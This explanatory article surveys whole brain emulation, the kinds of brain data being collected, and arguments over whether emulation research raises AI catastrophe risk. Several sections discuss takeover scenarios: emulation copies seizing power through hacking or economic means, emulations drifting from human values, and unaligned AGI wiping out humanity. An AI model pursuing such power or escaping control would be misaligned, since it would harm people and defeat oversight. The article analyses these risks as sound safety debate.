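# Whole brain emulation and AI risk: whether producing detailed brain data makes an AI catastrophe more likely

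## What brain data and brain emulation are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to capture its parts and their connections, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Laboratories do have a fast-growing stock of brain data, meaning measurements of a brain's wiring, molecules or activity and of the behaviour recorded with them. They also have working models of some small brains and of parts of larger ones. Researchers disagree over whether producing such data will make a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) more or less likely.

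The programme took shape in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a two-day workshop for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap of the technologies to build and the assumptions that might fail. They thought brain emulation had an advantage over AI as a goal because researchers could measure how far they were from reaching it. The workshop deferred questions about ethics and social consequences. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, assessed the field's progress and also kept to technical questions. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

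### Simulation and emulation

Both works rely on a distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by running through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions quite convincingly, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

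Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction formally. Let x(t) be the internal state of a system at time t. Given an input I, the state changes by a rule f, and the system produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics (three neurons are enough for chaos), so two near-identical copies would soon drift apart and no model of a brain could strictly meet this test. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does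 something the original brain might have done.

Researchers don't yet know how detailed an emulation has to be, and Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved in 2025. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought the necessary level was somewhere between networks of spiking neurons (a spike is the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal) and the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. Proponents hope that below some level the finer detail stops mattering, much as a programmer can copy a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

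*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) proposes a working threshold for counting a model as a brain emulation. The model would need a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, neurons modelled in several compartments, chemical signalling with feedback, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. No existing model meets this threshold. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are at the far end of Schons's scale from emulation, as very successful simulations of what people write.

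Much of the argument about AI concerns partial brain emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom used this phrase for models of subsystems or small volumes of tissue. In the AI debate, the term more broadly covers any model, method or piece of knowledge that reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent without reproducing the whole brain.

### Kinds of brain data

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity while it is alive, map its structure after death, and build a model that fits both. Every recording or mapping method misses a great deal.

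The least invasive methods measure brain activity from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. It covers the whole brain of an awake person, but the signal is slow, and each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields this activity produces. Both are much faster than fMRI but locate activity even less precisely. Zanichelli and colleagues consider fMRI and EEG too coarse for emulation and say little more about them.

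MRI and MEG are the methods that suit healthy volunteers, and the datasets are getting large. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford University team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of MRI and MEG data from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The team plans to train an AI model of the human brain on this data. In the first round, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026).

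Researchers use this kind of data to build encoding models, which predict brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. A current example is *Noema* (Adeli, 2026), which predicts the fMRI response to an image. A researcher can then alter the predicted activity in one region and see what the model predicts for the others. Noema is a simulation in the sense above, since its parts do not correspond to neurons.

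To record single neurons, researchers have to place electrodes inside the brain. These detect individual spikes with millisecond precision, typically from a few hundred to a few thousand cells at a time. In people, researchers use them only during neurosurgery or in clinical research. One team used high-density probes during operations to record up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Even small samples can be informative. In three patients, another team found single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to the meanings of words.

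Calcium imaging records far more cells. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons light up when calcium rises inside them, which happens when they are active, and then film the neurons through a microscope. The technique has recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex at once, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. It isn't used in human brains because it requires genetic modification. No method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously. The closest recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

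A recording shows only which neurons were active together. To learn which neurons drive which others, experimenters switch chosen cells on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and watch how the rest respond.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain, or in part of one, and the connections between them. It is made from dead tissue, usually by electron microscopy. A laboratory preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick, images each slice, and uses software to trace every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which takes much of the labour. The finished map shows the shape of each neuron and its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons.

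A wiring map shows very little of the brain's chemistry. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, point to the receptors on which transmitters act, the ion channels that set how readily a neuron fires, and neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how a whole circuit works without leaving a visible trace in its structure. This loss matters even for the worm, the simplest case. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when experimenters stimulated the worm's neurons one after another and measured the effect across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often differed from what the wiring would predict, because some of them travel outside the synapses.

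Expansion microscopy recovers some of the missing information. Researchers swell the tissue until individual synapses are visible under a light microscope. Labels on chosen proteins survive the process, so one image shows both wiring and molecules. When Schons wrote in October 2025, nobody had produced a connectome with molecular labels. Either kind of map shows the brain only at a single moment, because the animal has to die before the map can be made. It therefore cannot show plasticity, the changes in neurons and their connections by which a brain learns.

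Behaviour also counts as brain data when researchers record it alongside the other kinds. They need it to test a finished model, and sometimes they build the model from it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of fruit fly courtship whose makers filmed 459 pairs of flies after genetically silencing one or another type of visual neuron in the males. Although the team trained the model on behaviour alone, its internal activity had a 35 per cent correlation with activity they measured in real flies, which is modest but well above zero.

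A connectome shows how neurons are connected, but not the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs and changes over time. Modellers have to work out those rules before a map can run as a model, a step called functionalisation. In small animals, they can fit the rules to recordings of activity. In a mouse, light scatters too much for researchers to image the deeper brain cell by cell, and in a person the obstacles are worse. So for mammals, modellers would have to infer much of the function from structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

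### How much of any brain researchers have mapped

The neuron counts and volumes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Size | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | whole nervous system, about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | 0.04 mm³ | whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
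| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain |

The worm's connectome came first, in 1986, as a composite of several individuals. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of neurobiologists, computer scientists and proofreaders, published a map of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The newest and largest complete map is of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it on 3 September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It has more than 166,000 neurons in 11,691 types and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a path from the eye to the neurons that move the legs and wings. All of it comes from a single animal, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. Zanichelli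 and colleagues' list already included an earlier release of the same map. In October 2025, Schons counted eleven complete connectomes, nine of worms and two of flies.

The mammalian samples are less complete than they appear in the table. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 identified cells in the human sample when it was first released.

Computing power is well ahead of the available brain data. Schons writes that a modern laptop can run a model the size of an insect's brain. On a much larger scale, one group ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The group had no human wiring diagram, so it estimated the connections from ordinary brain scans. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the longer report, concludes that a shortage of good experimental data holds back better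 models more than hardware or algorithms do.

That ranking is only approximate. For simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues also name computer memory and the speed of the links between processors as bottlenecks. The lack of a method for inferring a brain's function from its structure is arguably an algorithmic gap as well, although they expect to close it with more data, by recording brain activity in small animals and then mapping the same animals' brains. But if data is the scarcest input, the people who collect, publish or withhold it have more influence over the pace of the field than the people who build its computers. This is a large part of why the dispute over AI risk centres on data.

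### Two routes to harm

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from what it aims to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value, and current methods for doing this are imperfect. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, on the view that the order in which they arrive can matter a great deal.

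Some supporters of emulation would count it among the protective technologies. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like the brain's would be easier to align. But the field also advertises benefits that could add to the risk from AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that engineering based on partial results would be useful for AI. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems as one use of brain models, and Schons hopes that the energy efficiency of brains will inform work on AI and robotics.

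One way brain data could lead to catastrophe is by speeding up brain-inspired AI before anyone knows how to align it. Brain-inspired AI is built on principles taken from the brain without copying any particular brain, so this could happen without a finished emulation. A learning rule recovered from a piece of mouse cortex might be enough, if it made AI systems much more capable.

The other route is that models of people could give AI systems power over people. A system that could predict how someone would respond to a given image or argument could choose the one most likely to influence them. This would not require anyone to understand how the brain computes its response, and a good simulation might work as well as an emulation. The two routes also depend on different data. A mouse connectome is relevant mainly to the speed of AI progress and hardly at all to persuasion, while the reverse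 is probably true of 140 hours of scans of a person watching films. A rule about releasing data could therefore block one route without blocking the other.

Privacy is another, separate concern. Brain data can harm the people it comes from, for example by revealing an illness to an employer or insurer. Getting consent and removing names can reduce that harm, but these measures would not slow the development of AGI. A model that predicts how people in general respond could also still harm people whose brains were never scanned.

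## The case for emulating a brain before building other AI

The oldest position in this dispute is that researchers should try to finish a whole brain emulation before anyone builds AGI by another route. Its supporters argue that people would have a better chance of building safe AGI if some of the builders were digital copies of humans, able to work much faster than anyone can today. They don't claim that emulations would be harmless.

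### Emulation as a stepping stone

Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gave an early version of the argument. Most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill the people in it, she argued, so the designer of a powerful AI has to hit a very small target among all the goals it might have. An emulation starts close to that target, because it copies a particular person along with that person's goals, and people generally want other people to survive. (Salamon added a "maybe" here, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.)

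Salamon and Shulman didn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the period ends either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research. The case for building emulations first therefore depends on whether that period leaves people better prepared than they were before it, and Salamon thought it probably would.

Her main reason was that emulations could have much more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of any rival in building the atomic bomb. If a project with a similar lead reached emulation first, and had the hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would experience about four thousand years in which to work on safety before a competitor caught up.

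People could also prepare for emulations in a way they can't for an unfamiliar machine. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a conference abstract, Salamon pointed out that existing knowledge of human psychology would help a project decide, before the technology existed, whom to copy and what institutions to put them in. Supervisors could then restart an emulation from a saved copy and test it repeatedly. Salamon compared this to the panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance of every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

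Emulations would also find it easier than biological humans to keep track of an experimental AI. Faster computers speed up the AI, which makes it harder for a human to follow, but they speed up emulations too. Salamon expected AI projects in a world with emulations to rely more on theory and less on brute force, because fast emulations would supply a lot of thinking for each unit of computing power.

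The idea was popular in the small community that discussed it. Salamon reported that in an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI.

Supporters have since added more practical arguments. A developer could have a digital person check each of an AI's decisions, which would be too slow and expensive with ordinary staff. Emulations could do much of the work that companies want AI for, so building AI would be less profitable. And a society that had dealt with criminal emulations would have learned to police its large computers. The argument about profit is the weakest, because an economy full of emulations would probably grow very fast, and a smaller share of a much larger economy could still pay for more AI research than goes on now.

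Interest revived when people began to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting near Oxford to which the institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers. The organisers said the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and that effort did not bring other risks. The workshop's three favourite projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. By 2025 the institute was offering $5 million a year for neurotechnology meant to make AI safe and running a $1 million prize for "lo-fi" emulations, according to the notice for *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025).

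### Dangers from emulations that work

The features that make emulations useful to a careful project would also make them dangerous if others controlled them. Salamon described "clans" of copies of a single person that could take over by economic means or by hacking. These copies might coordinate far better than any group of different people, and they could multiply as fast as someone could supply computers. At a 2019 workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, its founder Randal Koene raised the case of a single bad actor who becomes an emulation and gains power over everyone else. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley 2019) summarised the discussion.

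Emulation could also make power permanent. A government could restart its emulated officials from a saved copy whenever their loyalty slipped. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its profile of whole brain emulation that, because digital people don't age or die, their existence could fix a society's values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian regime.

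An emulation also might not keep the values of the person it copied. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, his book on AI far more capable than humans, argued that an emulation might need to be more accurate to capture someone's values than to perform well. Even with a perfect copy, it is hard to predict how a person would behave after waking up in a computer, becoming much more intelligent and seeing a chance to take over the world. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, added that giving up part of one's humanity may be an advantage. Somebody will probably make a slightly less human emulation if it works better.

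Competition could have the same effect. At the 2023 workshop, the economist Robin Hanson described what an economy of cheap emulations might look like. He concluded that most emulations would be copies of the few most productive humans, working long hours for subsistence wages. These workers would be quite different from the patient, hand-picked safety researchers in the emulation-first argument.

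Emulations might also suffer. At the same workshop, Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, called them an easy case for AI welfare because they are so much like humans. A sadist with a stolen copy of an emulation could create thousands of people and torture them, and some critics consider this possibility reason enough to slow the field down.

Supporters reply that a bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad AI. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) observed that the world already had seven billion beings of human-level intelligence and none of them had taken it over. The brain's tangled structure should also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. The first point isn't very reassuring, because none of those seven billion could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster, and Eth relies on these abilities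 when he describes what emulations could do for safety. In *Superintelligence 27*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace also doubted that emulations would arrive more gradually than AI.

### The second transition

Bostrom sees a central difficulty with the emulation-first plan: society would have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to other AI. If AI came first, there would be only one, because AI would make emulation obsolete for most purposes. He expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology because its designers can leave out relics of evolution in the brain, and because copies of a program can pass skills to each other directly, while human minds have to use language.

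Bostrom gives the total risk in a note. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the first transition and p₂ the chance in the second, given that people got through the first, then

total risk = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

Building emulations first is therefore safer only if they make the later transition to AI much less dangerous. Bostrom thinks they probably would, and his example is more extreme than Salamon's. A project with a six-month lead whose emulations ran at 100,000 times human speed would have fifty thousand subjective years to work on controlling AI. But he finds the comparison "very unclear" once he adds the risk of the transition to emulations, and he thinks building them first is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how biological humans would handle the transition to AI.

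The calculation of subjective time depends on only one project having emulations. A commenter in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if everyone gets fast emulations, reckless AI projects gain as many subjective years as careful ones, and the race is as close as before. Another commenter replied that a group in sole control of emulation would have no strong reason to rush to AGI, because it would already have most of what AGI could give it. This seems right, but the safety benefit then depends on a concentration of power, which is among the worst dangers of emulation.

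Eth thinks two transitions are still better than one, though he agrees that the second would carry most of the risk. A team of emulations of unusually able and ethical people might fail to build a safe AGI, but he thinks biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. He expects the public to insist on ethical candidates for emulation while the technology is new. Some proposals for aligning AI also rely on people judging its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply far more of these judgments than biological humans can.

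Eth concedes that ethical people may not be the ones copied if firms choose whom to copy based on profit. He takes some comfort from Hanson's prediction that emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, but Hanson also predicts fiercer competition, which may lead firms to skimp on safety. Tallinn doubted whether emulations could keep up with AI at all, and compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars.

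### What a push towards emulation might produce instead

This case assumes that work towards emulation leads to emulation. From early on, researchers in the same circle worried that the work would lead to brain-inspired AI. Salamon was "most uncertain about" whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and she noted that progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI.

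The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, discussed this question at a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The main finding of the workshop's report, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, was the group's best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (WBE is whole brain emulation). The tie-breaking consideration was that a push would, if anything, bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The participants were already very pessimistic about the alternative, and put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14 per cent if AI built from the ground up came first. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected these opinions, and a "win" may have meant something more demanding than avoiding catastrophe, so the 14 per cent only indicates how pessimistic the group felt.

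The report also concluded that brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation. One reader objected that models of single neurons help an engineer build AI about as much as transistors do. The reply was that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers will also be able to simulate the simpler parts of a brain well before they can simulate all of it.

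*Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the objection. Bostrom calls the problem a "technology coupling", a term he credits to Shulman, in which developing one technology tends to lead to another. He accepts that emulation might need no major theoretical insight, but he expects the work to produce a wealth of anatomical data and much better models of networks in the cortex. He thinks this progress has "a good chance of enabling neuromorphic AI before full-blown whole brain emulation". Someone who aims for emulation as the best outcome could then end up with neuromorphic AI, the worst, when aiming for the second best might have succeeded.

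Bostrom gives no numbers for any of this. He calls the strength of the coupling "debatable" in the book. He is a little more definite in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, his article for The Conversation, where he says that efforts towards emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. Other experts disagree. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, concluded with Koene at the 2019 workshop that emulation research might not help AI very much, because it depends more on low-level knowledge of neurons than on knowledge of the brain's algorithms. Foresight Institute's 2023 report records that there was no consensus.

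Bostrom thinks brain-inspired AI would be worse than other AI for two reasons. Its builders could copy parts of the brain without understanding how the whole system works, and the result, unlike an emulation, would not have human motives by default. He distinguishes emulations from brain-inspired AI by whether the system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a human being.

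Eth turned these reasons into a graph comparing three routes to AGI: de novo AGI, which programmers build from scratch; neuromorphic AGI, which borrows the main features of the brain's design; and whole brain emulation. The graph plots how safe he expects a system to be against how closely it resembles a human brain. Expected safety falls at first, because more resemblance makes a system messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values. It rises steeply near the end, because very close resemblance brings human values with it. The curve is J-shaped, with neuromorphic AGI at the bottom and emulation at the top.

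The J-curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements, but it shows why a half-finished emulation project is worrying, because the project could stop at the bottom of the curve. Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't raise the chance that neuromorphic AGI comes first.

The left-hand side of the curve no longer fits how AI is built. Bostrom hoped that people who built AI from first principles would have to understand it deeply, but the leading companies now train very large neural networks on data and don't understand the results deeply. If this AI is about as opaque as brain-inspired AI would be, then brain-inspired AI adds less danger than Bostrom and Eth supposed, and the remaining objection is mostly the 2011 group's point about time.

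People who accept the coupling can still try to fund the parts of the field that help emulation most and AI least, but they disagree about which parts those are. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the likeliest bottleneck and so a natural place for more funding. Bostrom considered brain scanning a better choice than modelling for anyone who wanted to limit the spillover. Eth favoured tiny probes that could record inside living neurons, arguing that emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AGI probably doesn't.

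Eth admits that his probes would also help neuromorphic AGI arrive before de novo AGI. But he thinks emulation and neuromorphic AGI will probably arrive close together, with de novo AGI well before or well after both. A five-year speedup could change the order of two technologies due two years apart, but not twenty years apart. His argument holds only if the gap between the two brain-based technologies is much smaller than the gap between them and de novo AGI.

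### The verdict in numbers

None of these researchers offers a full set of probabilities, but invented ones make the structure of the disagreement easier to see. Suppose AI on its own carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose emulations carry a 5 per cent risk and cut the risk from the AI that follows to 14 per cent. Suppose also that a push for emulation has a 60 per cent chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, which carries a 30 per cent risk, and a 40 per cent chance of producing emulations.

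| Path (all figures invented) | Working | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI first | | 20% |
| Emulation first, then other AI | 5% + (95% × 14%) | 18.3% |
| A push for emulation that may yield brain-inspired AI | (60% × 30%) + (40% × 18.3%) | 25.3% |

On these figures, it would be better to get emulation before other AI, but pushing for it would still be a mistake. So someone can agree with everything Salamon and Eth say about emulations and still oppose funding them.

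The advantage in the second row is small. It disappears if the risk from emulations themselves rises from 5 to 7 per cent, or if they reduce the later AI risk only to 16 per cent. But whether to push for emulation depends most on the chance of getting brain-inspired AI. With the other figures unchanged, a push reduces the total risk only if that chance is below about 15 per cent. At 60 per cent, making emulations safer hardly helps. The emulation path would need a total risk of 5 per cent to break even, and the first transition already carries that much, so the later AI would have to be perfectly safe.

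A push might also achieve nothing, with ordinary AI still arriving first. That possibility reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion. Each percentage point of probability that a push moves from ordinary AI to emulation lowers the risk by 0.017 percentage points, and each point it moves to brain-inspired AI raises the risk by 0.1. To avoid raising the overall risk, the push therefore has to be about six times as likely to put emulation first as to put brain-inspired AI first.

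Two other beliefs could justify the push. One is that brain-inspired AI is only slightly riskier than the AI it would replace. If its risk were 21 per cent instead of 30, the push would leave the total risk about the same even with a 60 per cent chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead of emulations, ignoring any harm from AI arriving sooner. The other is that ordinary AI is very dangerous. If AI alone carries a 50 per cent risk, brain-inspired AI 60 per cent, and AI after emulations 25 per cent, the push gives a total risk of 47.5 per cent, slightly lower than doing nothing.

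This fits Bostrom's view that the people who should want to promote emulation are those who are very pessimistic about controlling AI, not too worried about brain-inspired AI or a second transition, and convinced that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar view. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but not that speeding up emulation would be good overall. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first.

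## The case that emulation research is harmful by default

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a finished emulation of a human could save the world, but he wants people to stop trying to build one. He co-wrote a paper on reasoning under mathematical uncertainty and now advocates raising human intelligence by genetic means. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he warned that partial success at emulation could be a major advance towards AGI. In 2026 he expanded this warning into a full argument and defended it against readers' objections.

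Benson-Tilsen goes further than Bostrom, who thought that work on emulation had a good chance of producing brain-inspired AI first. Benson-Tilsen thinks that any project capable of reaching a human emulation will almost certainly give AI developers something dangerous along the way, whatever its members intend.

### The premises

His argument has five premises:

1. A true emulation of a human would help humanity enormously.
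2. Researchers can't build one without first producing partial brain emulations.
3. Once the work is well advanced, these partial emulations contain some of what makes human brains powerful.
4. AI developers are better placed than emulation researchers to exploit them.
5. Faster progress in AI capabilities makes human extinction more likely.

If all five are true, emulation research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded. Most projects that make progress will stop short of that point, so anyone proposing a new one needs a special reason to expect a better result.

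Benson-Tilsen defines a true emulation as a program that behaves as a human would over long periods as well as for a few seconds. He expects an emulated person to become more intelligent by modifying their own software and then, somehow, to stop AGI from killing everyone. He doesn't think this is safe, since the person might damage their own values or be corrupted by power. But he believes superhuman AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, and he thinks the gamble is probably well worth taking by comparison. One reader thought this was too generous, arguing that a few greatly enhanced emulations would create an extremely unequal society, and that the powerful in such societies have rarely treated everyone else well. If that reader is right, the case against the research is stronger than Benson-Tilsen makes it.

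Benson-Tilsen uses "partial brain emulation" in the broad sense given earlier, which covers methods and knowledge as well as working models. A partial emulation doesn't have to speak, think or learn, so even a model of a single neuron would count if it stayed accurate for long enough.

This breadth makes it easy to accept that partial emulations will come first, but harder to accept that they are dangerous. Researchers already have models of the fly's brain, and it isn't obvious what an AI company would do with them. Benson-Tilsen answers that a project whose results contain nothing powerful hasn't got far towards emulating a human, and that AI developers will probably take anything powerful a project does produce. So he is claiming only that projects do harm if they are going well.

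For the same reason, he doesn't oppose neuroscience as a whole. He thinks obscurity protects the brain's algorithms for now, and that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to expose them soon because the problem is hard. An emulation project is more dangerous because it can't succeed without those algorithms.

AI developers have an advantage because their job is to find uses for ideas about intelligence, and they have the computers and software to do it quickly. Some are already looking to the brain for ideas, including Flourish, a startup that has reportedly raised $500 million (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

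Benson-Tilsen also argues from the history of alignment research. He thinks researchers who worked publicly on the ingredients of AGI sped up AI, and that neither they nor those who avoided these ingredients found out how to align it. He expects emulation researchers to speed up AI in the same way, however good their intentions. For this reason, he now thinks that he and his co-authors probably shouldn't have published their paper on mathematical uncertainty. The analogy won't persuade anyone who thinks public alignment research has done more good than harm.

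### Why partial results would come first

Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is very unlikely to arrive all at once, because a brain has many features that modellers must get right and some are much harder to study than others. In an all-at-once scenario, a project might spend 95 per cent of its effort designing a scanner, collecting no brain data, and then switch the machine on and get everything it needed. An AI company would have nothing to take until the last moment.

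A human emulation would have to reproduce the electrical behaviour of neurons, their chemical signals, the growth and loss of connections, and slow changes in gene activity that alter how quickly or strongly a cell responds. Researchers could solve any one of these without the others, or solve it for only some kinds of cell. The surface of the brain is easier to reach than the core, common cells are easier to study than rare ones, and a circuit that repeats throughout the cortex takes less work than many circuits that each occur only once. With more money, researchers would solve the easy parts sooner, but Benson-Tilsen expects the hard parts to remain unsolved for some time afterwards.

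Benson-Tilsen's 2024 overview gives the duration of brain processes as an example. Researchers have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know very little about processes that take more than about five seconds. Benson-Tilsen thinks these slow processes are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. Most people working on emulation don't study them because they already have enough other problems to solve.

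The field's own plans support him on the order of events. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to emulate worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies first, then apply what they learn to mammals. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal in the next several years, and that human emulation might happen within our lifetime. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes human emulation on that timescale as a "monumental task" that depends on further breakthroughs and on industrialising the whole neuroscience pipeline. So researchers would probably have working models of small brains and incomplete models of larger ones for years, perhaps decades. An emulated worm probably wouldn't be useful to an AI company, but later models might be.

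Some supporters reply that the job is easier than it sounds, because the finest detail may not matter. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, but modellers who leave out a detail still have to capture its effects. For example, if the changing shape of a neuron's membrane affects how the neuron behaves, they have to find out how, even if the finished model contains no membrane.

Another suggestion is to build an excellent model of one neuron, or of one small column of cortex, and copy it across the brain. Benson-Tilsen answers that a component that good would itself be a dangerous partial emulation. This is one of his better points, and it applies to other shortcuts too. A method that makes the whole brain easier to emulate will usually make parts of it easier to emulate, and an AI developer may need only the parts. He also considers a project that shares nothing until it succeeds and one that copies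 the brain without trying to understand it. He thinks neither would work in practice.

The last part of building an emulation may be the hardest, because an emulation has to be very human before anyone can rely on its values. Benson-Tilsen thinks many separate features of the brain are necessary for a person to care about others in the normal way, and that an emulation missing one of them might not be safe to run. An emulation project starts with none of these features and has to add them one by one. According to the overview, they may come late because the structures beneath the cortex, which have an especially large role in what people value, are more varied than the cortex and so take more scientific work to model. A project could therefore build a capable system long before it could give that system humane values.

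### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation researchers could try to avoid some of this work by training a model to fill in whatever they can't measure. They would build in the brain data they have and adjust the unknown parts until the model matched coarse brain recordings, behaved correctly, or performed a task well.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a human brain's activity at the level of single cells will probably never be possible, so some method of this kind looks hard to avoid. They would prefer to infer function from structure, and they cite the encouraging result that a synapse's size in mouse cortex predicts its strength. Benson-Tilsen points out that this recovers only one electrical property. Researchers would still need to know how neurons change over minutes, hours and days, and he sees no plausible plan for finding out.

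He objects to gap-filling because the training would improve the model's abilities much more than its likeness to a human. There are many ways to make a system work, and only a few match how a human brain works. It is also easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it is humanlike or good. Training the model to imitate people doesn't solve the problem. Large language models imitate human writing quite well, but they don't work the way brains do, and he doesn't expect them to behave as humans would in unfamiliar situations.

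Benson-Tilsen imagines a patched-together emulation that is just like a particular person for 30 seconds. It then begins to learn by rules found in training, which work about as well as those in human neurons but are different. The longer it runs, the less it resembles the person. An emulation was supposed to be trustworthy because it copied a human's values along with the rest of the human, and each trained part weakens that reason for trust. The project would also have shown AI developers how to turn a piece of a brain into a more capable and less human AI.

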